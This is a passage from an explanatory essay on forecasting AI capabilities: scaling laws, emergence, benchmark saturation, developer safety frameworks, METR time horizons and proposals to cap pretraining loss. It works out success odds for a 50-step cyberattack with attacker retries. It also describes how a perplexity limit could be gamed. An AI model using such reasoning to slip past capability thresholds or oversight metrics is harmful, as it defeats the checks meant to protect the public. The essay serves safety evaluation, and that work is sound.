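They fitted this formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. In their comparison, the formula's average error was 2.0% of the actual score, against 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. They seem to have left the hardest tests out of that comparison, because the formula's average error over all twelve tests was 4.7%. Its error was 9.7% on mathematical word problems and 13.4% on one set of programming problems.

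Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite. When they predicted scores in one step from model size and training text, the average error was more than 30 points. But they were predicting much further ahead, since their two target models used about 80 and 200 times as much computation as their largest small model. Krajewski and colleagues also left out training runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. That is reasonable for predicting how an existing ability will improve, but it means the method can't predict when an ability will first appear.

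Direct prediction has one well-known success. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI predicted its results on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation. It predicted the average logarithm of the success rate, which is a smooth metric. Krajewski and colleagues note that results on individual problems could get worse as models grew, even though the average improved smoothly.

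### Looking for progress before the score moves

A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to predict the steps of a solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models worked solutions and measured how well they predicted each next piece of text. The measures included whether the actual next piece was among the model's five most likely predictions and how uncertain its predictions were. Combining the measures with different ways of weighting the pieces, such as giving rare ones more weight, produced 80 possible metrics. The solutions came from stronger language models, but human experts could also write them.

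They tested the method on a single training run of a 7-billion-parameter model. They used copies saved during the first 80,000 steps to predict its scores on ten tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further into training. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 when predicting from ordinary loss and 5.5 when predicting from the amount of training.

This is a promising result, but the new metrics were the best predictor on only five of the ten tests. On one of the others, their prediction was off by 6.9 points, while the prediction based on the amount of training was almost exactly right. The tests were also fairly easy and multiple-choice, and Patel and colleagues haven't shown that the method can predict scores this far ahead on hard reasoning problems.

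*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast a model's test scores from its earlier scores and its predictions on many individual pieces of text. This method doesn't assume that average loss contains all the relevant information, or that scores follow an S-shaped curve.

For tasks without a list of options, researchers can instead count rare successes. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) has a model keep attempting a task until it succeeds once or twice. If two successes take 20,000 attempts, the success rate is about 1 in 10,000. Suppose three successive models succeed once in 100,000 attempts, once in 10,000 and once in 1,000. A short test would probably miss this progress, but the success rate rises tenfold with each model. If that continued, the next two models would reach 1% and 10%.

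The method works only if random guessing never succeeds, so it doesn't suit multiple-choice tests. Attempts must also be quick to run and check. Even many failures don't prove that a model can't do the task, because a model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail 3,000 times in a row about 5% of the time. If each attempt takes hours, researchers can't make enough of them to measure such low rates.

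Researchers also want to know how often a model will succeed if it gets many tries. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this formula to each problem separately and then averages the results. Averaging first can give a different answer. Suppose a model solves 1% of problems on the first attempt. If it has a 1% chance on every problem, 100 attempts will solve about 63% of them, but if it always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the rest, 100 attempts will still solve only 1%.

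### Using other models' test scores

All these methods need access to the model or its training data, but an outside forecaster may have only published test scores. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a few numbers for general ability can summarise their scores. Patel and colleagues list work by Ruan and colleagues (2024) that fits a hidden scale of ability to the scores of public models. A forecaster can then relate a particular task to that scale instead of to loss.

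This takes little compute because it requires no new training, and it can combine models from different companies. It could also pick up progress that doesn't show in loss, which Ivanov's estimate suggests is about half of the progress over time. But it needs many models with scores above chance. If every model scores zero on a new task, we can still rank the models on the scale, but we can't tell how far up the scale the task lies.

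### Fine-tuning a weaker model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning can bring out an ability in a model that would otherwise perform no better than chance. With more examples, fine-tuning can bring out the ability in weaker models.

They used this to forecast when stronger models would have the ability without fine-tuning:

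1. Take copies of a small model from different points in its training, all of which score no better than chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of task data, and test it again.
3. For each amount of data, find the pretraining loss at which scores start to rise.
4. Fit a curve to these turning points, and extend it down to the few examples that a user would put in a prompt.

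The formula for the turning point, E (no longer the floor of the loss), is

E = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is now the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants.

On four tests, including exam questions and mathematical word problems, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 units of loss of the true one, and often much closer. In some cases the method worked even when reaching the true turning point took four times as much computation as the models used to predict it.

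An error of 0.1 in loss can still be large. If a model's loss is 0.5 above its floor, and training on ten times as much text removes a fifth of that gap, then it amounts to a tenfold error in the amount of text. Snell and colleagues tested the method on abilities that larger models already had, so they could check the answers but weren't making real forecasts. Still, this is the most direct attempt at the hardest case, in which no available model can do the task yet.

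Fine-tuning may give an early sign of abilities that a model doesn't yet show. If a few hundred examples are enough to bring out an ability, the model was probably close to having it already. But fine-tuning can also teach the model superficial features of the test, such as the expected form of an answer.

### When wrong answers get in the way

A smooth rise in the probability of the right answer doesn't always produce a smooth rise in the score. On a multiple-choice question, the right option needs a higher probability than every wrong one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that puts a probability of 40% on the right one of four options. The model gets the question right if the other three have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has 50%.

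A model can even start getting a question wrong while its loss on the right answer falls. If the probability of the right option rises from 1% to 2% while that of a wrong option rises from 0.5% to 3%, the model switches from the right option to the wrong one.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much the choice of metric matters, using five families of models and twelve tests. For each question, they calculated how closely a model's result tracked its training computation. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of questions. That figure fell to about 40% when they used the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, and it fell further when they marked answers only as right or wrong.

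The Brier score is smooth, and it made some jumps disappear in the 2023 paper on emergent abilities. It did not solve this problem, because it still depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options.

These shifts don't reliably cancel out over a whole test, either. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, the model may miss a question it used to get right, and there is no reason to expect it to get a different one right instead. Forecasters could try to predict the probability of each wrong option separately. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models improve, but for a given probability of the right option, those of the wrong ones can differ by several orders of magnitude.

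This problem is worst for individual questions. Bhagia and colleagues found that the total score on at least some tests can still be fairly predictable.

### How many tasks follow a predictable curve?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance rose suddenly, went up and down, was very noisy, showed no trend or got worse as loss fell.

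Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers set up their experiments, so the 61% figure doesn't mean that 61% of abilities are unpredictable. In one set of models, a test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend, but those models covered only a narrow range of losses. A trend was clearer in another set with a wider range. A test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one study and a smooth one in another, but the two studies used different numbers of answer options.

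Krajewski and colleagues got good fits on all twelve of their tests by using the same training method and data mixture throughout. These fits can fail if the data changes. When they trained models on ordinary web text instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics, scores on programming and mathematics tests stayed near chance.

The text used to measure loss matters too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text. Which collection seemed better on one test of conversation depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code.

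Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, treat loss as a guide to ability only when the training data stay the same. This seriously limits forecasts of new commercial models, because companies often change the data between models. They also add reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss doesn't measure.

Predicting the loss can also be difficult. The 2026 paper fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, trying different settings, such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step. With only 4 settings for each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 256, the fitted law accurately predicted the loss of a model about eight times larger than any used to fit it. For even larger models, laws fitted to different samples of runs gave different predictions, mostly because the floor of the loss is hard to estimate from models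 whose loss is still far above it.

Models with the same training data and similar loss can still have different skills. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* reports that, among Pythia models of the same size, those that learned to continue a repeated pattern had similar training losses to those that never did. Loss may be a good guide to a model's average score on a broad test but a poor guide to one narrow skill.

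### Forecasting a single training run

Developers usually do only one training run for their largest model, so forecasts based on the average of many runs can be wrong for that single run.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues on English grammar shows the difference. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule and a simpler shortcut. The correct rule moves the main clause's helping verb to the front, so "the dog that can swim will bark" becomes "will the dog that can swim bark?" The shortcut moves the first helping verb in the sentence, which gives "can the dog that swim will bark?"

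The 80 trained copies of each model differed only in their random seed. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on questions where the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. If seven out of ten six-layer models had learned the correct rule, their average would also have been 70%, even though no single model scored near that.

For a task like this, a forecast should give both the chance that a run learns the ability and how well it does if it succeeds. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the average score on a counting task fell over a range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded. The average among successful runs never fell.

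Luck probably matters less once models are well past the size at which an ability first becomes possible. Zhao and colleagues' half-billion-parameter models split into two groups after retraining on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When 1.5-billion-parameter models were retrained on the same mixture, all 80 copies scored around or above chance. But people most want forecasts for abilities that are just becoming possible, where luck matters most.

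Similarly, Frank's vocabulary model describes a whole population well but not individual children. It closely matched the standard percentile curves for CDI scores, but a few CDI forms per child weren't enough to predict how much that child's vocabulary growth would speed up.

Psychologists can expect next year's toddlers to learn much as this year's did, but AI developers keep changing how they build models, so a norm based on last year's models may no longer apply. However, developers can test a model as often as they like during training, while few parents would fill in a CDI form every day.

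### The record of public forecasts

Most public forecasts about AI rely at least partly on people's judgement. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

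Todd's own forecast was also too low. Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Models had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

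Random errors would have made roughly as many forecasts too high as too low, so most forecasters had probably underestimated the trend. But this is weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because one unexpectedly fast year for AI could make nearly all of them too low at once. The forecasts also provide little evidence about the methods above, since Todd was scoring people's predictions, and few of those people had access to a company's training runs.

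Scores rose even more sharply on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch had revised the problems since the launch, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the revision is very unlikely to account for a difference this large.

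The rise was certainly fast. That doesn't mean there was a break in the trend. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 97.6% means odds of about 41 to 1. To get from one to the other in 14 months, the odds have to grow by about 61% a month. If they had grown at exactly that rate throughout, the score would have been:

| Month | Score under steady growth in the odds |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5% |
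| November 2025 | 26% |
| February 2026 | 59% |
| May 2026 | 86% |
| September 2026 | 97.6% |

These figures are calculated, and the real scores in between may have been different. On this hypothetical path, the score rises 21 points in the first four months and 33 in the next three. That could easily look like a sudden take-off, even though the odds grow at the same rate every month.

A forecast can also miss a score by many points even when its timing is off by less than a year. At the same monthly rate, a score takes about seven months to rise from 32% to 94%. If scores on FrontierMath as a whole rose that fast, they passed 32% in about February 2026. Todd's forecast would then have been more than 60 points too low, but it would have put the 32% score only ten or eleven months too late.

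To find a true break, a forecaster would need to collect the scores of many models released along the way and check whether the odds started growing faster at some point and kept doing so. Ganger and Brent tested children's vocabulary growth in a similar way. Most of the scores would have to come from before models neared the maximum, since a model at 97.6% can gain at most 2.4 more points, however much better it gets at mathematics.

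## Forecasting dangerous capabilities

AI developers have promised to strengthen their safeguards before their models can do certain dangerous things, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. To keep this promise, they must notice when a model is getting close. But they run their full tests at intervals, so an ability that develops quickly could become dangerous between tests.

### Thresholds, tests and margins

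Leading developers publish safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous abilities in advance and say what they will do when a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical training create and use weapons of mass destruction. A level of ability like this is called a capability threshold. One way to test for it is to have beginners simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much more often those with help succeed.

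Such trials are slow, so developers also rely on automated tests. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework combines automated tests that measure proxies for the dangerous ability with slower "deep dives" that check those tests' results.

The early frameworks tied testing to effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test at every doubling, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company's October 2024 rule was to run the full tests once six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold.

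Testing at intervals is safe only with a margin large enough that a model that passes today will still be below the threshold at the next test. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set this margin at six times the effective compute. Anthropic (2026) reports that one set of tests was three days late in the first year, and that the company then lengthened the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin, because Anthropic couldn't confidently predict abilities that far ahead, so it relied on rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that it might need numerical predictions later.

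So the margin depended on whether abilities can jump, which researchers were debating. If they can, a model well below a threshold today may pass it after a modest increase in compute.

The other two companies have created safety margins in different ways. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and the company warned that a later version might reach the dangerous level within months. OpenAI has sometimes added safeguards before the evidence was conclusive. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied its stronger biological safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm.

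Outside testers can also leave a safety margin by considering future models as well as the current one. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an assessment of GPT-5 that also considered whether near-future models would pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and, with each new model, a system card describing tests and safeguards. One of its thresholds is AI speeding up AI research so much that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate takes one year. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that at this threshold Anthropic will pursue goals from a public roadmap, described as "no hard commitments". The current policy therefore gives the public more regular information but attaches less definite consequences to crossing a threshold.

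### Jumps between tests

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists among its limitations that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale". The company had recently seen something close to this. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Claude Mythos Preview was far ahead of the trend on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic seemed to have made at least six months of normal progress in two months, so a margin designed to last six months would have run out in two.

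The next models didn't continue at that pace. The August report covers a successor, Model 2, which Anthropic was using heavily internally. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic considered it a noticeable improvement, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been.

A narrower test shows how hard it is to forecast from a few models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores for how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A forecaster extrapolating from those two scores would have predicted a further decline, but Model 2 scored 62.8%.

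Even after a model exists, it can be hard to tell whether it has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. METR later had access to much of Anthropic's private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

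Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Understanding AI illustrates their usual life cycle with MMLU, the exam questions mentioned earlier. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. No model can legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same life cycle. They give little indication of how close models are to the danger threshold while every model fails, and they can't measure how far models have passed it once every model succeeds.

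In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in the post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. That doubt seems right, because the tests show what one model can do with the help the testers gave it. Forecasting a step change requires a series of measurements that were already changing before the model passed.

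At the end of that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Delaying a release gives testers more time before the public can use a model, but it helps less with risks inside the company, where staff may already be using the model.

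### A task with 50 steps

Many feared abilities involve long tasks. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps, all of which have to work, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing the attack is that probability raised to the 50th power. The last column of the table assumes the model notices 90% of its failed steps and can retry each of those once.

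| Chance that each step works | Chance that all 50 work | Chance with one retry of noticed failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 38% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 70% |
| 0.98 | 36% | 89% |
| 0.99 | 61% | 95% |

In the middle column, raising the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.98 takes the model from almost certain failure to success in more than a third of attempts. Exact-match scoring of long sums has the same effect, but it is more extreme here because there are more steps.

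Testers could therefore measure single steps and calculate the chance of completing the whole task, but they would need very precise measurements. If a model succeeds on 980 of 1,000 test steps, its true success rate per step could easily be anywhere from about 97.1% to 98.9%. The chance of completing all 50 steps would then be between 23% and 57%.

The bigger objection is that real steps aren't independent. For example, some targets are easier than others. Suppose a model's reliability is 0.99 per step on half of the targets and 0.91 on the other half. Calculating from the average, 0.95, gives an 8% success rate. But the model would complete 61% of the attacks on the easier half and about 1% on the harder half, or 31% overall.

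Average reliability can also make a model look closer to success than it is. If 49 steps of a task work 99% of the time and one works 1% of the time, the average step is 97% reliable. If every step were that reliable, the model would complete the task 22% of the time. The real figure is 0.6%, because the weak step fails in 99% of attempts. Once the model learned that step, its success rate would jump to about 61%.

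Agents also recover from errors, and the last column shows the effect. A model with a reliability of 0.90 raises its success rate from 0.5% to 38% by learning to notice its mistakes, even if it makes just as many on the first try. A test that stopped at the first error would miss this improvement. Recovery doesn't always help, because some errors can't be undone and a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

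An attacker may be able to use a model that is too unreliable to automate a business's accounts. If the model succeeds 0.5% of the time, 200 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. So a capability threshold should depend on how many attempts an attacker can make, and not only on whether the model usually succeeds.

### How long a task can models complete?

METR measures ability by the length of tasks. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then have a model attempt the same ones. They fit a curve to the results:

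P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, s sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes and so would probably complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long. This doesn't mean the model can work for only that long, or that it needs as much time as a person.

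The horizon's growth looks regular enough to forecast. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in which the horizon of more recent models doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Starting from Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon a year later would be about 16 hours at the slower rate and about 52 hours at the faster one. Over six months, Anthropic's longest interval between risk reports, it would grow 1.8-fold at the slower rate and 3.3-fold at the faster one.

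The measure is useful because it turns all-or-nothing results on many tasks into a number that can keep rising. A model that fails every 10-hour task can still show progress on 2-hour tasks. But the 50% horizon doesn't determine the horizon at other success rates. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents might have a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, like the 50 equally risky steps. If so, Opus 4.5 should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

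The choice of curve matters even more at low success rates. For an attacker who is content to succeed one time in ten, Ord's model gives a task length of about 16 hours for Opus 4.5, while METR's curve, fitted to the 50% and 80% figures, gives about 200 hours. The second number is unreliable because it lies far beyond the tasks that METR's measurements cover well. But the two curves agree at 50%, so we can't tell from the headline figure which is more accurate.

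*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* raises a different criticism, that METR's horizon mixes stamina with knowledge and problem-solving. Short tasks in METR's collection, such as a web search, tend to be easy and require little special knowledge, while long ones often involve programming machine-learning systems. A model could therefore improve its horizon by learning more about machine learning, without getting better at keeping a long project on track. This is a serious problem for forecasting cyberattacks, which may require a different mix of skills.

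### Has progress really changed pace?

The more recent of the two doubling times is shorter. This could reflect a sudden change in the growth rate, or the rate might have been rising gradually all along. Ganger and Brent asked the same question about toddlers' vocabularies.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's measure began rising 40% faster in October 2024. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures and found no acceleration in one of them, where a single straight line fitted best. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such conditions. If so, part of the acceleration is limited to particular kinds of task, and a forecaster shouldn't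 assume that it extends to every dangerous ability.

A reader of *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objects to such findings because a bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one. The bend adds parameters, and with few data points these can end up fitting a single unusual AI model. Ganger and Brent avoided this problem by comparing two curves with three parameters each. Researchers who compare a bent line with a straight one need to penalize the bent line for its extra parameters or check it against models released afterwards.

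### Rare behavior in a widely used model

A model can also seem to become dangerous suddenly when only the number of users has changed. If it does something harmful once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it. After release, 100 million conversations would produce about 100 cases.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict this from small tests. They gave each query its own elicitation probability, the chance that this particular query produces the harmful behavior. For a specific answer, they could calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to each piece of text, without waiting for it to appear. They then looked at the highest probability among all the queries tested, and how it rose as they tested more. It followed a pattern roughly like this:

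−log p = c / n^a

where p is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, and a and c are fitted constants. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The formula then gives the last three rows of this table.

| Number of queries | Highest chance for any one query |
|---|---|
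| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The first 1,000 queries would probably not trigger the behavior. A million queries would probably include at least one that triggers it in about one of every 15 runs.

Jones and colleagues could forecast model behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemistry or seeking power for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This is one of the better results in the field because it predicts something developers care about from evidence they can collect before release. But the forecast assumes the public will ask the same sort of questions as the testers. People trying to misuse a model will search for queries that work, and agents will meet situations that no one wrote into a test. The forecast also applies to only one fixed model, so the developer has to repeat it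 for each new model.

### Should loss set the limits?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using a smooth metric to pace AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that most abilities come from a single process, learning to predict a huge amount of text, and that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. He also published OpenAI's results.

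*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects, based on recent progress, further transformative abilities when the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. But he says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and that developers may not be testing for them yet. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

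Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't.

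There is a good argument for using loss here. A test for biological weapons capabilities can reveal only what its designers thought to look for, while loss covers everything that helps predict the text. Loss has also stayed useful while many benchmarks became too easy, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Unlike a limit on computation, a limit on loss accounts for better algorithms, because a company that achieves the same loss with half the computation still reaches the limit.

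But knowing a model's loss isn't enough to predict its abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's loss curve. The two-step forecasts of test scores had the same problem, since the second step, from loss to ability, often failed. Here no one has even drawn a curve for that step, because the abilities are unknown.

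Loss also doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, which are large by OpenAI's own figures. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining results despite being almost three years apart, so most of the company's progress in between must have come from later training. A tester who watched only the loss would have seen almost no change. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

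Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection in December. He calls loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he argues that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The last point matters most for safety, because a company that has reached the limit would still want a better model and would put its effort into training that the limit doesn't measure.

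Pre-training perplexity could be quite easy to game. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to pieces of text that do occur. A less extreme version would also work. If 1% of the pieces contained a Z and the model gave each a probability of 10^−30, its average loss would rise by about 0.7, roughly doubling the measured loss of a model at the level that worries Pachocki. An auditor would spot this trick at once but might miss a subtler one.

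Honest companies would also have trouble comparing their loss figures. Loss is an average per piece of text, and companies split text into pieces differently. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by adding up the loss over the whole text. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,300 pieces with an average loss of 0.70, and another splits it into 1,950 pieces with an average of 0.50. The second looks far better on average, but its total loss is higher, at 975 compared with 910. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models use many more pieces per word than OpenAI's, so comparing average losses would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. This problem seems fixable if an independent body holds a shared set of test texts.

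*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. A model that always ranks the right piece first but gives it a probability of only 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Another model might give the right piece 99% in four cases out of five and 10% in the fifth, where it ranks a wrong one first. Its loss would be lower, at 0.47, although it is right less often.

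### A kink in the smooth metric

Oddly, OpenAI's loss curve isn't smooth. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to it, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is about seven times as fast.

A sevenfold change is hard to explain by the extra parameters in a bent line, though there are only about a dozen models. The measurement could still be misleading because OpenAI used only a small amount of text from its own codebase. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If the figures don't correct for this, the older models could look too good in comparison, which would make early progress look slower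 and the later acceleration larger.

The curve also plots loss against release date, so a break in it doesn't imply a break in the scaling law. If OpenAI suddenly used much more computation, or found much more efficient methods, loss could fall seven times as fast while still following the same law. The kink may therefore reflect a change in the company's training rather than in how models learn. This distinction hardly matters to testers, because they need to know when dangerous abilities will appear.

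At the old rate, OpenAI's models would take about 11 months to pass through Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new rate, they would take about seven weeks, less than the shortest interval between Anthropic's risk reports.

How much a model would gain in that window depends on the floor of the loss, which nobody knows. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the loss above it. With the β of 0.1 used as an example earlier, that would be like training on about nine times as much text. If the floor is 0.40, the same drop removes only a fifteenth, which would be like training on twice as much text.

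Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, as one part of a larger set of limits. They worry more about overhang, the advances that companies would discover but not use while the limit held. If a company later broke the limit, or someone stole its methods, models could catch up very fast, causing the kind of sudden jump that the limit should prevent. They also think current pretraining may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

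Loss would work better as a signal to test again than as a limit on its own. A rule to repeat the full tests whenever loss falls by a set amount would have required more frequent testing after February 2026, while a fixed interval would not have. As AI speeds up AI research, a fixed interval will probably cover more and more progress. Developers would need a second trigger for reinforcement learning, such as a rise in METR's time horizon.

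### What testers can do

If a dangerous ability depends on a new mechanism, testing only finished models is a mistake. Testers should also examine copies saved at short intervals during training, and track the loss on groups of similar examples rather than the average loss. They could also fine-tune a copy on a few examples to see whether the ability is nearly there. As with grokking, the difficulty is knowing what to look for.

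The measurement critique leads to advice that is easier to follow, which is to record more than pass or fail. Testers can record how many steps a model completed, where it failed and how many hints it needed, and they can repeat short tasks often enough to count rare successes. Several models that all score zero on a complete attack may get through 5, 15 and 35 steps. These counts give early warning of a complete attack if the remaining steps are no harder than the others. If the 36th step requires a quite new ability, a forecaster who extrapolates from the counts will expect success too soon.

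McMurray's explanation gives forecasters a reason to study how difficulty is spread across tasks. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the times people take to do them are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 1,000 hours. Each doubling of a model's time horizon then adds about six tasks to its score. If 60 of the tasks instead take between four and eight hours, the doubling from four to eight hours could add most of those 60. By timing people on the tasks, testers can find such clusters before any model reaches them. They can then expect a steep rise there and test more often as models approach it.

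One way to apply the leverage view is to look for the skill that is holding a model back. In the 50-step example with one very unreliable step, a tester could give the model the result of that step and see whether it completes the rest. If it does, the model is only one skill short of the dangerous ability. The next model may learn that skill, but an attacker might not have to wait, since a person, a software tool or another company's model could supply it.
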